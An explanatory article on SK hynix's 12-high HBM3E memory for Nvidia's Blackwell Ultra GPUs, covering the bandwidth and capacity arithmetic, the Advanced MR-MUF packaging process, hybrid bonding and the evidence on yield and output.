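# SK hynix's 36 GB 12-high HBM3E memory for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs

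## What is the 36 GB stack, and what does it do in a Blackwell Ultra GPU?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of vertically stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Each stack sits beside a processor and is joined to it by a very wide connection. In September 2024, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix began mass-producing a 36-gigabyte (GB) stack of HBM3E, the fifth generation of HBM, with twelve DRAM dies (bare chips cut from a silicon wafer). Each Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight stacks of this kind as its memory. Blackwell Ultra is the 2025 upgrade of Nvidia's Blackwell processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells it as the B300 and, paired with Nvidia's own CPU, as the GB300.

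### Why AI processors need memory that is both large and fast

A large language model is mostly a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To answer a prompt, a GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This second phase, called decoding, relies heavily on memory. According to *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout, each decoding step reads all the model's weights and the user's key-value cache to produce a single token. The cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. The GPU does very little arithmetic with each number it reads, so it spends much of its time waiting for more data.

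Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore limits how fast the answer appears. Capacity limits how many users an operator can serve in one batch. Batching lets one reading of the weights yield a token for each user, but each added user brings another key-value cache, and eventually the memory is full. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the key-value cache can rival the model in size.

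Processor speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). This limits decoding more than traditional training, which performs more arithmetic for each byte it moves. But reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, runs into the same limit because it makes models generate a great deal of text (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

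### How an HBM stack is built

The base die, a logic chip at the bottom of the stack, connects the memory to the processor. The DRAM dies sit on top of it, eight in an "8-high" stack and twelve in a "12-high" stack. Each DRAM die in HBM is roughly 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce (2025).

Signals and power travel through the dies in vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and between the dies through tiny solder joints called microbumps. Only the top die can do without TSVs, since nothing lies above it. TSVs take up room that could have held memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare SK hynix's HBM3, which stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, with a DDR4 chip from the same company that stores 0.296.

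The stack is fast mostly because it has many data connections. An HBM3E stack has 1,024, which SK hynix divides into 16 channels, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Ma and Patterson list a standard DDR5 server module at 51 GB per second. Its connections run at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, which implies that it has only 64 of them.

An ordinary circuit board can't fit more than a thousand separate wires into so small a space, so the GPU and its stacks sit together on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The Next Platform's *We Can't Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough* reports that the memory must be less than 2 millimetres from the GPU for the signalling to work. Heat-sensitive DRAM therefore sits right next to a processor that draws more than a kilowatt.

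### The September 2024 announcement

SK hynix (2024) announced the start of mass production of the 36 GB stack on 25 September 2024 (26 September in Korea). It said the stack was the world's first mass-produced 12-high HBM3E, had the largest capacity of any HBM at the time, and could carry 9.6 billion bits per second (9.6 Gbps) over each data pin. The previous maximum for HBM3E was 24 GB, in an 8-high stack. SK hynix used thinner dies and an assembly process it calls Advanced MR-MUF to make the new stack no thicker than the old one.

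SK hynix planned to supply customers "within the year" but did not name them. KED Global's *SK Hynix mass-produces 12-layer HBM3E for Q4 shipment* (2024) reported that industry observers believed Nvidia was among them. By March 2025, SK hynix was describing mass production and supply of the 12-high stack as already achieved, in a statement published in StorageNewsletter's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025).

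One performance claim in the announcement deserves a check. SK hynix said that a GPU with four of the stacks could read all 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, 35 times a second. At two bytes per parameter the model occupies 140 GB. Four stacks at full speed deliver about 4,915 GB per second, and 4,915 divided by 140 is 35. So the figure is a division sum on the rated speed, and no benchmark needs to lie behind it. (Four stacks hold 144 GB, so the weights would leave 4 GB for everything else, including the users' caches.)

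### The capacity and bandwidth sums

The capacity of a Blackwell Ultra GPU follows directly from the die. Each DRAM die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 GB:

- 12-high: 12 dies × 3 GB = 36 GB per stack, and 8 stacks × 36 GB = 288 GB per GPU
- 8-high: 8 dies × 3 GB = 24 GB per stack, and 8 stacks × 24 GB = 192 GB per GPU

The whole 50% increase comes from four more dies per stack. The capacity of each die and the number of stacks per GPU are unchanged.

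A stack with 1,024 connections, each running at 9.6 Gbps, has a bandwidth of 9,830 gigabits per second, or 1,229 GB per second. Eight such stacks would reach 9.83 terabytes (TB) per second. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X* gave the same total when the stack went into production, but warned that real products were unlikely to run at full speed.

The stacks run below their rated speed in Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia's technical article *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* lists eight 12-high stacks with a total capacity of 288 GB, an 8,192-bit connection and a bandwidth of 8 TB per second. That works out to 7.8 Gbps per pin, about 81% of the rated 9.6 Gbps. (A correction note at the end of the article has "12 HBM stacks", which must mean 12-high stacks, since twelve 36 GB stacks would hold 432 GB.)

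The true pin rate may differ a little, because 8 TB per second is a round number. AMD lists the same bandwidth for an accelerator with 288 GB of HBM3E, but its specified memory clock of 8 GHz on 8,192 bits works out to 8.19 TB per second. Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight of the GPUs, lists a total of 62 TB per second, which implies a slightly lower rate of 7.6 Gbps per pin. At any of these rates, the GPU runs the stack well below its rated speed.

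Nvidia's article gives the bandwidth but doesn't explain the margin, so the reasons given here are partly inference. Tom's Hardware expected the margin because developers put reliability first. Power is another likely reason, since Nvidia, in a later article about its own HBM design, counts the memory's consumption against the accelerator's power budget and the cooling of its package. Continuity may also have mattered. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024) reported in *Nvidia's Christmas Present*, before the launch, that the B300 would keep the B200's pin speed. Nvidia also uses more than one supplier, and a GPU that accepts several makers' stacks can't depend on the speed of the fastest one. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a 36 GB, 12-high Micron stack that the firm took out of a B300, and The Next Platform gives Micron's HBM3E a signalling rate of 9.2 Gbps.

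The 9.6 Gbps rating is therefore of little use to a buyer of the GPU. In late 2024, The Next Platform guessed that the B300 might reach 9.6 TB per second, but it did not. Blackwell Ultra increased memory capacity by 50% and kept the same bandwidth. For its successor, Rubin, Nvidia lists 288 GB of next-generation HBM4 memory, the same capacity as Blackwell Ultra, with a bandwidth of 22 TB per second.

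### Which Blackwell products use which stack

Only some Blackwell GPUs use the 36 GB stack. The B200 and GB200 use 8-high stacks, and the 12-high stack arrived later with the B300 and GB300. TechInsights (2025) took a B200 apart and found eight SK hynix packages, each with eight memory dies over a separate controller die.

| Product | Stacks per GPU | Physical memory per GPU | Total memory Nvidia lists for a system | Nominal bandwidth per GPU |
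|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8 × 24 GB, 8-high | 192 GB | 1.4 TB (8 GPUs) | 8 TB/s |
| GB200 | 8 × 24 GB, 8-high | 192 GB | 13.4 TB (72 GPUs) | 8 TB/s |
| B300 | 8 × 36 GB, 12-high | 288 GB | 2.1 TB (8 GPUs) | 8 TB/s |
| GB300 | 8 × 36 GB, 12-high | 288 GB | 20 TB (72 GPUs) | 8 TB/s |

Eight GPUs with 288 GB each have 2.3 TB of memory in total, but Nvidia lists 2.1 TB for an eight-GPU system. The server maker Supermicro labels the 288 GB as physical memory in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), and less is available to software. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 268 GB as usable, and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB for the GB300.

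The gap is more likely to come from physical memory that software can't use than from a difference in units. Less memory is unavailable on the GB300 than on the B300, and the reason is unclear. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) attributes the gap to units. The driver on the paper's B300s reported 269 gibibytes, which is roughly 288 GB because a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. But the GB300 has the same physical memory and a higher usable figure, which units can't explain. The capacity of the dies doesn't fit the explanation either. Ma and Patterson give it as 3 gibibytes per die, so the 96 dies hold 288 gibibytes, 19 more than the driver reported.

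### What the extra memory permits

According to Nvidia's article, one Blackwell Ultra GPU can hold models of more than 300 billion parameters. The weights of a 300-billion-parameter model take up about 169 GB in NVFP4, Nvidia's compact number format. NVFP4 uses 4 bits per parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, which averages 4.5 bits per parameter.

On the nominal figures, that also fits in a B200, but it leaves only 23 GB for working memory, compared with 119 GB in a B300. The 50% increase in capacity therefore provides about five times as much room for working memory.

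If each user's conversation needs 5 GB of cache, the B200 has room for four users at once and the B300 has room for 23. The 5 GB figure is illustrative, as the real one varies widely with the model and the length of the text. When the caches exceed the available memory, the system has to pause some conversations or move their caches to slower memory outside the GPU.

The same example also shows what capacity can't do. Each decoding step has to read the weights and every cache in the batch, at 8 TB per second on either GPU:

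- The B200 reads 189 GB in about 24 milliseconds. Its four users get some 42 tokens per second each, 170 in total.
- The B300 reads 284 GB in about 35 milliseconds. Its 23 users get some 28 tokens per second each, 650 in total.

So the full B300 produces nearly four times as much text, but each user waits longer. With only four users, it would be no faster than the B200. These figures are upper limits that count only memory traffic and assume the model uses all its weights for every token. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token.

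Patel, Xie and Nishball found an effect of this kind in a simulation of two earlier Nvidia GPUs, the H100 with 80 GB and the H200 with 141 GB. When they modelled Llama 405B generating long chains of reasoning, the H200 produced about three times as many tokens per second, mainly because its memory had room for larger batches. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of capacity, because the H200 also had 43% more bandwidth, whereas Blackwell Ultra has no bandwidth advantage over the B200.

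When Zand and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on actual hardware, using servers with eight GPUs each, the B200s outperformed the B300s by 24 to 27%. The test used 150 prompts and answers of at most 256 tokens, and each server had well over a terabyte of GPU memory for a model of about 140 GB, so the B300's extra capacity wasn't needed. Immature software also explains some of the B300's weaker performance. On two servers with identical B300s, the wait for the first token differed by a factor of 2.1 because one ran a development build of the serving software. They recommend the B300 where memory per GPU is the limit and, for now, the B200 for models like Llama 3 70B.

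## How does Advanced MR-MUF fit twelve dies into the height of eight?

One cold plate cools the GPU and the memory stacks beside it, so their tops have to be level, and a stack can't grow taller when it gets more dies. The limit on package height stayed at 720 micrometres (0.72 mm) through HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026), so SK hynix had to fit twelve dies into the height that had held eight.

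SK hynix first used Advanced MR-MUF in 2023, to fit twelve dies into the height of eight in a 24 GB stack of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. Most of the published detail about the process describes that stack, and the 36 GB stack's exact dimensions may differ.

For the 12-high HBM3, SK hynix made the DRAM dies 40% thinner than in the 8-high version and the gaps between them 13% narrower. If dies and gaps had shrunk equally, a cut of one third would have been enough. But the gaps hold the microbumps and need room for resin, so they shrank much less and the silicon had to make up the difference. With one gap under each die, the sums are:

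- Silicon: 12 × 0.60 = 7.2 old die thicknesses in place of 8, a fall of 10%
- Gaps: 12 × 0.87 = 10.4 old gap heights in place of 8, a rise of 30%

The taller stack therefore has less silicon and more filler than the old one, in dies that are much easier to bend.

### Why thin dies bend and tall stacks stay hot

A finished die consists of silicon with layers of metal and oxide on it. These materials shrink by different amounts as they cool, which bends the die. A plate's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a die thinned by 40% keeps about 22% (0.6³) of its stiffness.

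When a die bends, part of it lifts away from the die below, and some solder bumps no longer touch their pads. Hundreds of thousands of bumps sit between the chips, according to Ju-heon Yang, an SK hynix engineer who worked on the 12-high HBM3.

The other difficulty is heat, which leaves the stack mainly through the top, where the cold plate is. One of the hottest spots is at the bottom, in the base-die circuits that exchange data with the GPU, so heat from there has to cross every die and gap. SK hynix attributes the problem to the longer path and the poorly conducting materials between the chips. Thinning the dies makes it worse, because oxide, which conducts heat much less well than silicon, then makes up a larger share of the stack. DRAM is also more sensitive to heat than most chips, because its cells lose charge faster when warm.

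### TC-NCF and MR-MUF, step by step

SK hynix's two rivals, Samsung and Micron, were using TC-NCF (thermal compression with non-conductive film) when TrendForce compared the methods in June 2024. SK hynix used it as well, up to the second generation of HBM. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a film of insulating resin between a die and the one below it.
2. A bonding machine presses the die down and heats it. The film softens, the solder joins the two dies, and the film sets around the joints.
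3. The machine does the same for the next die, until the stack is complete.

MR-MUF (mass reflow molded underfill) separates the soldering from the filling:

1. A machine places all the dies on top of one another, with empty gaps between them.
2. One heating step melts the solder throughout the stack and joins all the dies.
3. Liquid epoxy molding compound (EMC) flows into the gaps and hardens.

SK hynix adopted MR-MUF in 2019 for HBM2E, the third generation of HBM. Gyujei Lee, the company's head of package product development, told the SK hynix newsroom in 2024 that the company turned to MR-MUF after another packaging technology it was developing ran into reliability problems. He said the company had to persuade its management and customers that MR-MUF was ready.

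Heating the stack once takes less time than heating it die by die. According to SK hynix, EMC also conducts heat better than the film. MR-MUF allows up to four times as many thermal dummy bumps, which conduct heat but carry no signals.

Unlike TC-NCF, which holds each die flat while the solder sets, the original MR-MUF doesn't press on the dies during the main heating step, so a thin die can bend. The liquid underfill also has to reach the middle of a very narrow gap without trapping air.

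### What SK hynix changed

Lee said the original process had difficulty handling the thinner chips of the 12-high HBM3. In the company's 2023 interview about that stack, Jong-oh Kwon, who worked on the packaging, described three changes.

Manufacturers grind a DRAM wafer thin before they cut it into dies. SK hynix introduced a technique that keeps the wafer from bending as it gets thinner, but Kwon did not explain how it works.

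SK hynix also began to tack each die in place during stacking. A burst of intense heat fuses the bumps under the new die to thin pads on the die below, and these joints hold the die flat until the main heating step. This makes the process slightly more like TC-NCF, because it now also heats each die individually.

The remaining change is a new EMC, which SK hynix presses into the gaps under vacuum with 70 tons of force. The vacuum removes air that could leave voids in the resin. If the force acts on a whole 300 mm wafer of stacks, the pressure is nearly 100 times atmospheric pressure.

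SK hynix probably advertises the process as low-pressure because the machine applies little pressure while stacking the dies, when a push from above could bend or crack them. The 70 tons come after the solder has set, and the liquid pushes on each die from all sides.

### The performance claims and their baselines

SK hynix has published at least five figures for heat dissipation, which are easy to confuse because their baselines differ. They come from the 2023 interview, a later company article on MR-MUF, and a press conference in May 2024. *SK hynix Reports That Its 2025 HBM Volume Is Almost Sold Out* (Mujtaba, 2024) reproduces the company's main points from the press conference.

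| Claim | Applies to | Compared with | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat dissipation 36% better | HBM2E, with MR-MUF | HBM2, with TC-NCF | Company article |
| Heat dissipation 45% better | MR-MUF | "Previous technology", presumably TC-NCF | Press conference |
| Heat dissipation 10% better | HBM3E, with Advanced MR-MUF | 8-high HBM3, with MR-MUF | Company article |
| Heat dissipation 1.6 times as good | The new EMC alone | The original EMC | Company article |
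| Heat dissipation about 2.5 times as good | Advanced MR-MUF | Unclear | 2023 interview |
| Productivity 4 times as high | MR-MUF | "Previous technology" | Press conference |
| Productivity about 3 times as high | Advanced MR-MUF | Unclear | 2023 interview |
| Stacking pressure at 6% of the old level | MR-MUF | "Previous technology" | Press conference |

An overall gain of 10% is plausible given the resin's 1.6 times improvement. Heat in a 12-high stack has to cross about 30% more gap, so the improvement across the gaps is only about 23% (1.6 divided by 1.3). The whole stack should gain less than that, because the heat also has to pass through four more dies' worth of oxide and metal.

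The figure of 2.5 times doesn't fit with the others. Kwon's wording suggests a comparison with the original MR-MUF, but a resin that is 1.6 times as good can't make the whole stack 2.5 times as good. The figure doesn't fit a comparison with TC-NCF either. If MR-MUF is 45% better than TC-NCF and the advanced version adds 10%, the total improvement is about 60%, not the 150% that 2.5 times would mean. Kwon may have had a narrower measurement in mind, but the number isn't useful without a baseline.

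Even the better-documented figures are hard to interpret. SK hynix doesn't define "heat dissipation," which could mean the stack's thermal resistance or its temperature at a given power. The 36% figure compares two generations of memory, so it may include the effects of design changes unrelated to how the dies were joined.

If both productivity figures use TC-NCF as the baseline, they may differ because Advanced MR-MUF has the extra tacking step. SK hynix attributed the fourfold gain to a shorter process time, so that figure describes assembly speed, not yield (the share of stacks that pass their tests).

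Some press coverage misreported the company's claims. SK hynix put stacking pressure at "6% level", a cut of 94%, and TrendForce also reported a reduction to 6%. But Shen (2024), in *SK Hynix says 2025 HBM production almost sold out*, wrote that MR-MUF reduces the pressure by 6%. Mujtaba credits the advanced version with the 45% figure and the fourfold productivity, although the company credits both to the original MR-MUF in the points printed just above his text.

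### The Hot Chips talk of August 2026

Jaesik Lee, vice-president of package engineering at SK hynix America, compared the two methods in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. ServeTheHome covered the talk live, and its account contradicts what SK hynix had claimed for years. A Chinese report of the same talk, 凤凰网's *SK海力士披露下一代HBM内存先进封装技术，引入英特尔EMIB* (2026), reverses nearly every point in ServeTheHome's account.

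| | ServeTheHome | 凤凰网 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | TC-NCF | MR-MUF |
| Lower thermal resistance | TC-NCF | MR-MUF |
| Better tolerance of warpage | MR-MUF | TC-NCF |
| Harder to fill the gaps | MR-MUF | MR-MUF |

The two accounts conflict on heat and productivity, and ServeTheHome's is probably the wrong one. SK hynix is unlikely to have told a room full of chip designers that its own process is slower and hotter than its rivals', as that version implies. ServeTheHome also asked readers to excuse typos in its live coverage, which contains other errors. It says the 16-high HBM3E adds two dies to the 12-high stack, when it adds four. It also says SK hynix cut die thickness, gap height and bump pitch "roughly in half" for the 16-high stack, which can't be right because halving the dies and gaps would make that stack a third shorter than the 12-high one. 凤凰网 gives much more believable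 figures of 0.9 times the die thickness, half the gap height and 0.9 times the bump pitch.

The evidence on warpage is less clear, because SK hynix's statements support both versions. Gyujei Lee conceded that the original MR-MUF struggled with thin chips, which agrees with 凤凰网. But the company has also blamed the pressure in TC-NCF for bending chips, and at the 2024 press conference it credited Advanced MR-MUF with excellent warpage control. These statements are compatible if the original MR-MUF was the weaker method for thin dies and the tacking step compensated for that weakness.

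All this is an inference from two secondhand reports and the company's other statements, and the slide could show it to be wrong. If 凤凰网 reported the slide accurately, the talk agrees with SK hynix's earlier claims about heat, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same company.

### Sixteen dies and a taller package

In November 2024, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, announced the company's next HBM3E stack, a 16-high version with 48 GB (SK hynix, 2024). It used Advanced MR-MUF, and the company was developing hybrid bonding as a backup. SK hynix said the stack could improve AI training performance by up to 18% and inference by up to 32% over the 12-high version, and planned to commercialize it in 2025. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that production tests were under way and that supply was targeted for the first half of 2025.

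The 16-high HBM3E doesn't seem to have become a volume product. Nvidia went straight from 12-high HBM3E to HBM4. Kwak had said that the market for 16-high memory would open with HBM4 and that SK hynix was developing the HBM3E version to secure the technology, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Introduces World's First 16-High HBM3E, Providing Samples in Early 2025* (2024).

The dimensions that 凤凰网 reported may be part of the reason. Sixteen dies, each 0.9 times as thick as those in the 12-high stack, contain 20% more silicon in total, and halving the gaps doesn't necessarily save enough height to offset this. The package grew to 775 micrometres, 55 more than the limit for HBM3E. A customer probably couldn't have fitted it into a GPU package designed for the shorter stack.

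HBM4 made 775 micrometres the standard stack height. Jaesik Lee explained at Hot Chips that going higher is hard because manufacturers grind both the processor and the memory down to bare silicon before attaching the cold plate. Logic wafers are 775 micrometres thick, so a taller memory stack would stick out above the processor. By August 2026 SK hynix was mass-producing 12-high HBM4, while customers were still testing the 16-high version.

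Tom's Hardware reports that the dies in 16-high HBM4 are around 50 micrometres thick. That must be an upper limit, because sixteen such dies would be too tall, at 800 micrometres without the gaps and the base die. Lee says the main difficulty in making this stack is filling gaps half as high as before while keeping such thin dies flat. Both were already weak points of MR-MUF at twelve dies.

### Hybrid bonding

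Hybrid bonding would eliminate the microbumps and the resin between the dies. A machine places one very flat die directly on another at room temperature. The manufacturer then heats the dies to more than 200°C, which fuses their facing copper contacts and the oxide around those contacts.

Hybrid bonding leaves no gaps between the dies, so more of the height is available for silicon. 凤凰网 reported that SK hynix's figures at Hot Chips showed 24% thicker dies and 35% lower thermal resistance than with MR-MUF. Because stiffness rises with the cube of thickness, those dies would be almost twice as stiff, so hybrid bonding would reduce bending as well as heat buildup.

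The industry has long expected to switch to hybrid bonding, but the switch has been repeatedly delayed. In May 2025, Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4. The extra 55 micrometres of stack height then removed the immediate need for it, and manufacturers are now discussing heights of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-high stacks, which would delay the switch again. Jaesik Lee doesn't expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, the version after HBM4, which would make HBM5 the earliest possibility. SK hynix's first HBM4E samples used Advanced MR-MUF, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix ships first 12-layer HBM4E samples to AI customers*.

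*HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reported that cost and process control could delay hybrid bonding even beyond HBM5. Dishing is the slight hollow that polishing leaves in a copper contact, which can keep the contact from meeting the one opposite. SK hynix is also developing a cooling structure for HBM5, called iHBM, that draws heat away from the hot spot in the base die. Financial News (2026) reported that iHBM's manufacturing process builds on Advanced MR-MUF, so the company seems to be keeping the older method available.

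SK hynix has verified a 12-high stack made with hybrid bonding and was trying to raise the yield to a level fit for mass production, according to Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at the company quoted in Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*. Kim would not disclose the yield. In September 2026 Kim Ji-hoon, a manager at SK hynix, said the company would need a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years before adopting the technique, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). The article added that Nvidia was considering replacing the 12-high HBM4E planned for its Rubin Ultra processor with 8-high and 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4E, which don't need hybrid bonding at those heights.

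## What is known about the yield and output of the 12-high stack?

SK hynix doesn't appear to have published a yield for the 12-high HBM3E stack. The only yield percentage it has given for HBM3E dates from May 2024, four months before it began mass-producing the 12-high version. Its later statements on HBM3E yield contain no numbers, so the remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from sales.

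"Yield" can mean several things. In the prospectus for its US share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), SK hynix defines it as the percentage of good dies per wafer, which excludes losses during stacking. A manufacturer can also report the percentage of assembled stacks that pass their tests, or multiply the two percentages. For example, a company with 85% good dies and 80% good stacks could truthfully report a yield of 85%, 80% or 68%.

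### Where a stack can fail

Each part of the stack has its own typical faults:

- DRAM die: dust, impure materials or a flaw in the mask that prints the circuits can leave memory cells, or the whole die, dead.
- TSV: the copper may not fill its hole completely, or may crack, which breaks the connection through that die.
- Microbump: a bump may not join, or its solder may spread and connect it to a neighbouring bump.
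- Resin: trapped air leaves a void, which holds heat in and gives the bumps around it less support.

The final test then catches stacks with any of these faults, including stacks that work only when cool or below their rated speed.

A fault wastes more if the manufacturer finds it late. SK hynix inspects the dies before it cuts up the wafer, and scraps or laser-repairs those that fail, so a bad die found then wastes at most one die. A bad joint found after assembly can waste twelve good DRAM dies and a base die. It also wastes production time, which for HBM is more than two quarters from wafer to finished product, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024).

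Finding a faulty stack after it has been mounted next to a GPU is far worse than finding it before. Park Moon-pil, who heads HBM product engineering at SK hynix, said in November 2024 that a single DRAM defect can ruin a $70,000 accelerator system, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "The Secret to Being No.1 in HBM is Know-how"*. A Blackwell Ultra GPU needs eight working stacks. If 72% of stacks worked and nobody tested them first, only about 7% of GPUs would get eight good ones. If 1% of the stacks that passed testing were faulty, about 8% of GPUs would still have at least one faulty stack. Park said SK hynix had significantly shortened its test cycle, which used to take five months.

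### From eight layers to twelve

A simple model shows why four more dies make a good yield harder to reach. Suppose that 80% of 8-high stacks work, and that each layer succeeds independently with the same probability, p. Every layer has to succeed, so:

- 8-high at 80%: p⁸ = 0.80, which makes p 97.2%
- 12-high with the same p: p¹² = 0.72, a yield of about 72%
- 12-high at 80%: p¹² = 0.80, which needs a p of 98.2%

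To keep the yield at 80%, the manufacturer has to cut the failure rate per layer from 2.8% to 1.8%.

Height also reduces the number of stacks, whatever the yield. This is what 1,000 DRAM dies would produce in each case:

| | 8-high at 80% | 12-high at 72% | 12-high at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks started | 125 | 83 | 83 |
| Good stacks | 100 | 60 | 67 |
| Good memory | 2,400 GB | 2,150 GB | 2,400 GB |
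| GPUs supplied, at 8 stacks each | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The lower yield reduces memory output by about a tenth, but most of the fall in the number of GPUs comes from putting more dies in each stack. On its October 2026 earnings call, SK hynix said some customers were moving from 12-high to 8-high HBM4 stacks because supply was short and they wanted more stacks from the same capacity (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). Customers were asking for more than twice the volume it could supply. SK hynix added that shorter stacks need more base dies and more assembly work for the same amount of memory, which the table leaves out.

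The 72% is an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. MR-MUF processes all the layers together, so some faults ruin a stack however many layers it has. If every failure were like this, and twelve layers were no harder to process than eight, the yield would stay at 80%. With an even mix of whole-stack and single-layer faults, it would be about 76%. Testing the dies before assembly removes many bad ones, so the model's 2.8% would mostly represent damage and bad joints from assembly.

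The model's other error, in the opposite direction, is to give each layer the same chance of success in both stacks, even though the 12-high version has thinner dies and narrower gaps. Han Kwon-hwan, a vice-president whose team is responsible for HBM yield, quality and cost, said in February 2025 that the 12-high stack was technically harder to make than the 8-high. In the same interview, covered in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Vice President Han Kwon-hwan*, Han warned that unexpected problems can appear when production rises quickly, and that they are very hard to solve.

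### The 80% figure from May 2024

Kwon Jae-soon, SK hynix's head of yield, told the Financial Times in May 2024 that HBM3E had almost reached its target yield of 80% and that the company had cut the time needed to mass-produce the chips by 50%. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*, SK hynix had never disclosed an HBM3E yield before, and the industry had estimated it at 60 to 70%. TrendForce attributes that estimate to Business Korea. Neither report names the person or firm that made it, so Kwon's figure is the better evidence, although it comes from the company itself.

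That figure is not a yield for the 12-high stack. Kwon said in the same interview that SK hynix was concentrating that year on 8-high HBM3E, the version customers wanted most. Its mass production had begun in March. The company's prospectus says that yields are typically low when it first applies a new technology to an existing process, so the 12-high stack probably started at a lower yield than the 8-high stack had reached.

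Even for the 8-high stack, it isn't certain whether Kwon was counting stacks or dies. Asia Business Daily defines yield as the share of finished products that are good, which suggests stacks. If Kwon meant good dies per wafer, the figure would be more relevant to the 12-high stack, because both versions use dies of the same capacity, but it wouldn't account for assembly.

The same press coverage reported a TSV yield of 40 to 60% for HBM3E, which is hard to reconcile with an overall yield of 80%. If at most 60% of units survive a step they all must pass, the overall yield can't exceed 60%. The TSV figure may describe an earlier period or the whole industry, or Kwon's 80% may cover only the later steps. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake without knowing what each one covers.

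### What SK hynix has said since

On its October 2026 earnings call, SK hynix said that HBM3E had exceeded the "mature yield" it originally planned, and that its yields in both wafer production and assembly were among the best in the industry (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). HBM4 had also beaten its planned yield, and the company had raised the target.

This statement is better evidence than an anonymous estimate, because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. But SK hynix didn't say what the planned yield was, and nothing connects that figure to the 80% target of 2024. It also didn't separate the 8-high stack from the 12-high one, and it still listed both as products in its July 2026 prospectus. Most of its HBM3E was probably 12-high by October 2026, so a serious yield problem with that version would be hard to reconcile with the statement.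 The comparison with the rest of the industry can't be checked without figures from its rivals.

### What sales show about output

SK hynix doesn't publish the number of HBM3E stacks it makes, but its financial results roughly show how the ramp progressed. When it reported on the third quarter of 2024, just after mass production of the 12-high stack began, it was still moving from HBM3 to 8-high HBM3E. It planned to start supplying the 12-high version in the fourth quarter, according to its results statement, reposted by TechPowerUp. Sales rose sharply in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Posts Record-Breaking Q1 Operating Profit of 7.4 Trillion Won*. The company expected the 12-high stack to bring in more than half of its HBM3E revenue in the second quarter, according to its statement in DIGITIMES, *SK hynix announces 1Q25 financial results* (2025).

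That forecast was fairly solid because SK hynix agrees HBM volumes with customers a year in advance, so it already knew what they intended to buy. The main uncertainty was whether it could make enough.

Half of the revenue would come from less than half of the stacks, though. At the same price per gigabyte, a 12-high stack would sell for 1.5 times as much as an 8-high one, so 40% of the stacks would bring in half of the revenue. If the 12-high version sold at a premium per gigabyte, its share of the stacks would be smaller.

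A ramp like this rules out a yield too low for SK hynix to supply the stack in volume, but it doesn't show whether the yield is good or mediocre, because a manufacturer can make up for failures by starting more stacks. Shipping 1,000 good stacks requires starting 1,250 at a yield of 80% and 1,667 at 60%. The difference appears only in the manufacturer's costs and in how much other memory it could have made.

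Profits might be expected to reveal those costs, but memory prices have changed too much. In the third quarter of 2025 SK hynix reported a record operating profit of 11.4 trillion won. It credited the 12-high HBM3E stack and DDR5 memory for servers, but also a general rise in DRAM and flash prices, as set out in DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results* (2025). The company's prospectus separates volume from price for all its DRAM together, with each change measured against the previous quarter:

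| Quarter | DRAM volume | Average DRAM price | Stage of the 12-high HBM3E ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Up mid-single digits | Up about 10% | First supply planned |
| Q1 2025 | Down high-single digits | Flat | Sales take off |
| Q2 2025 | Up mid-20s % | Up low-single digits | Expected to pass half of HBM3E revenue |
| Q3 2025 | Up high-single digits | Up mid-single digits | Credited in record results |
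| Q4 2025 | Up low-single digits | Up mid-20s % | HBM4 shipments planned to begin |
| Q1 2026 | Flat | Up mid-60s % | HBM4 production growing |

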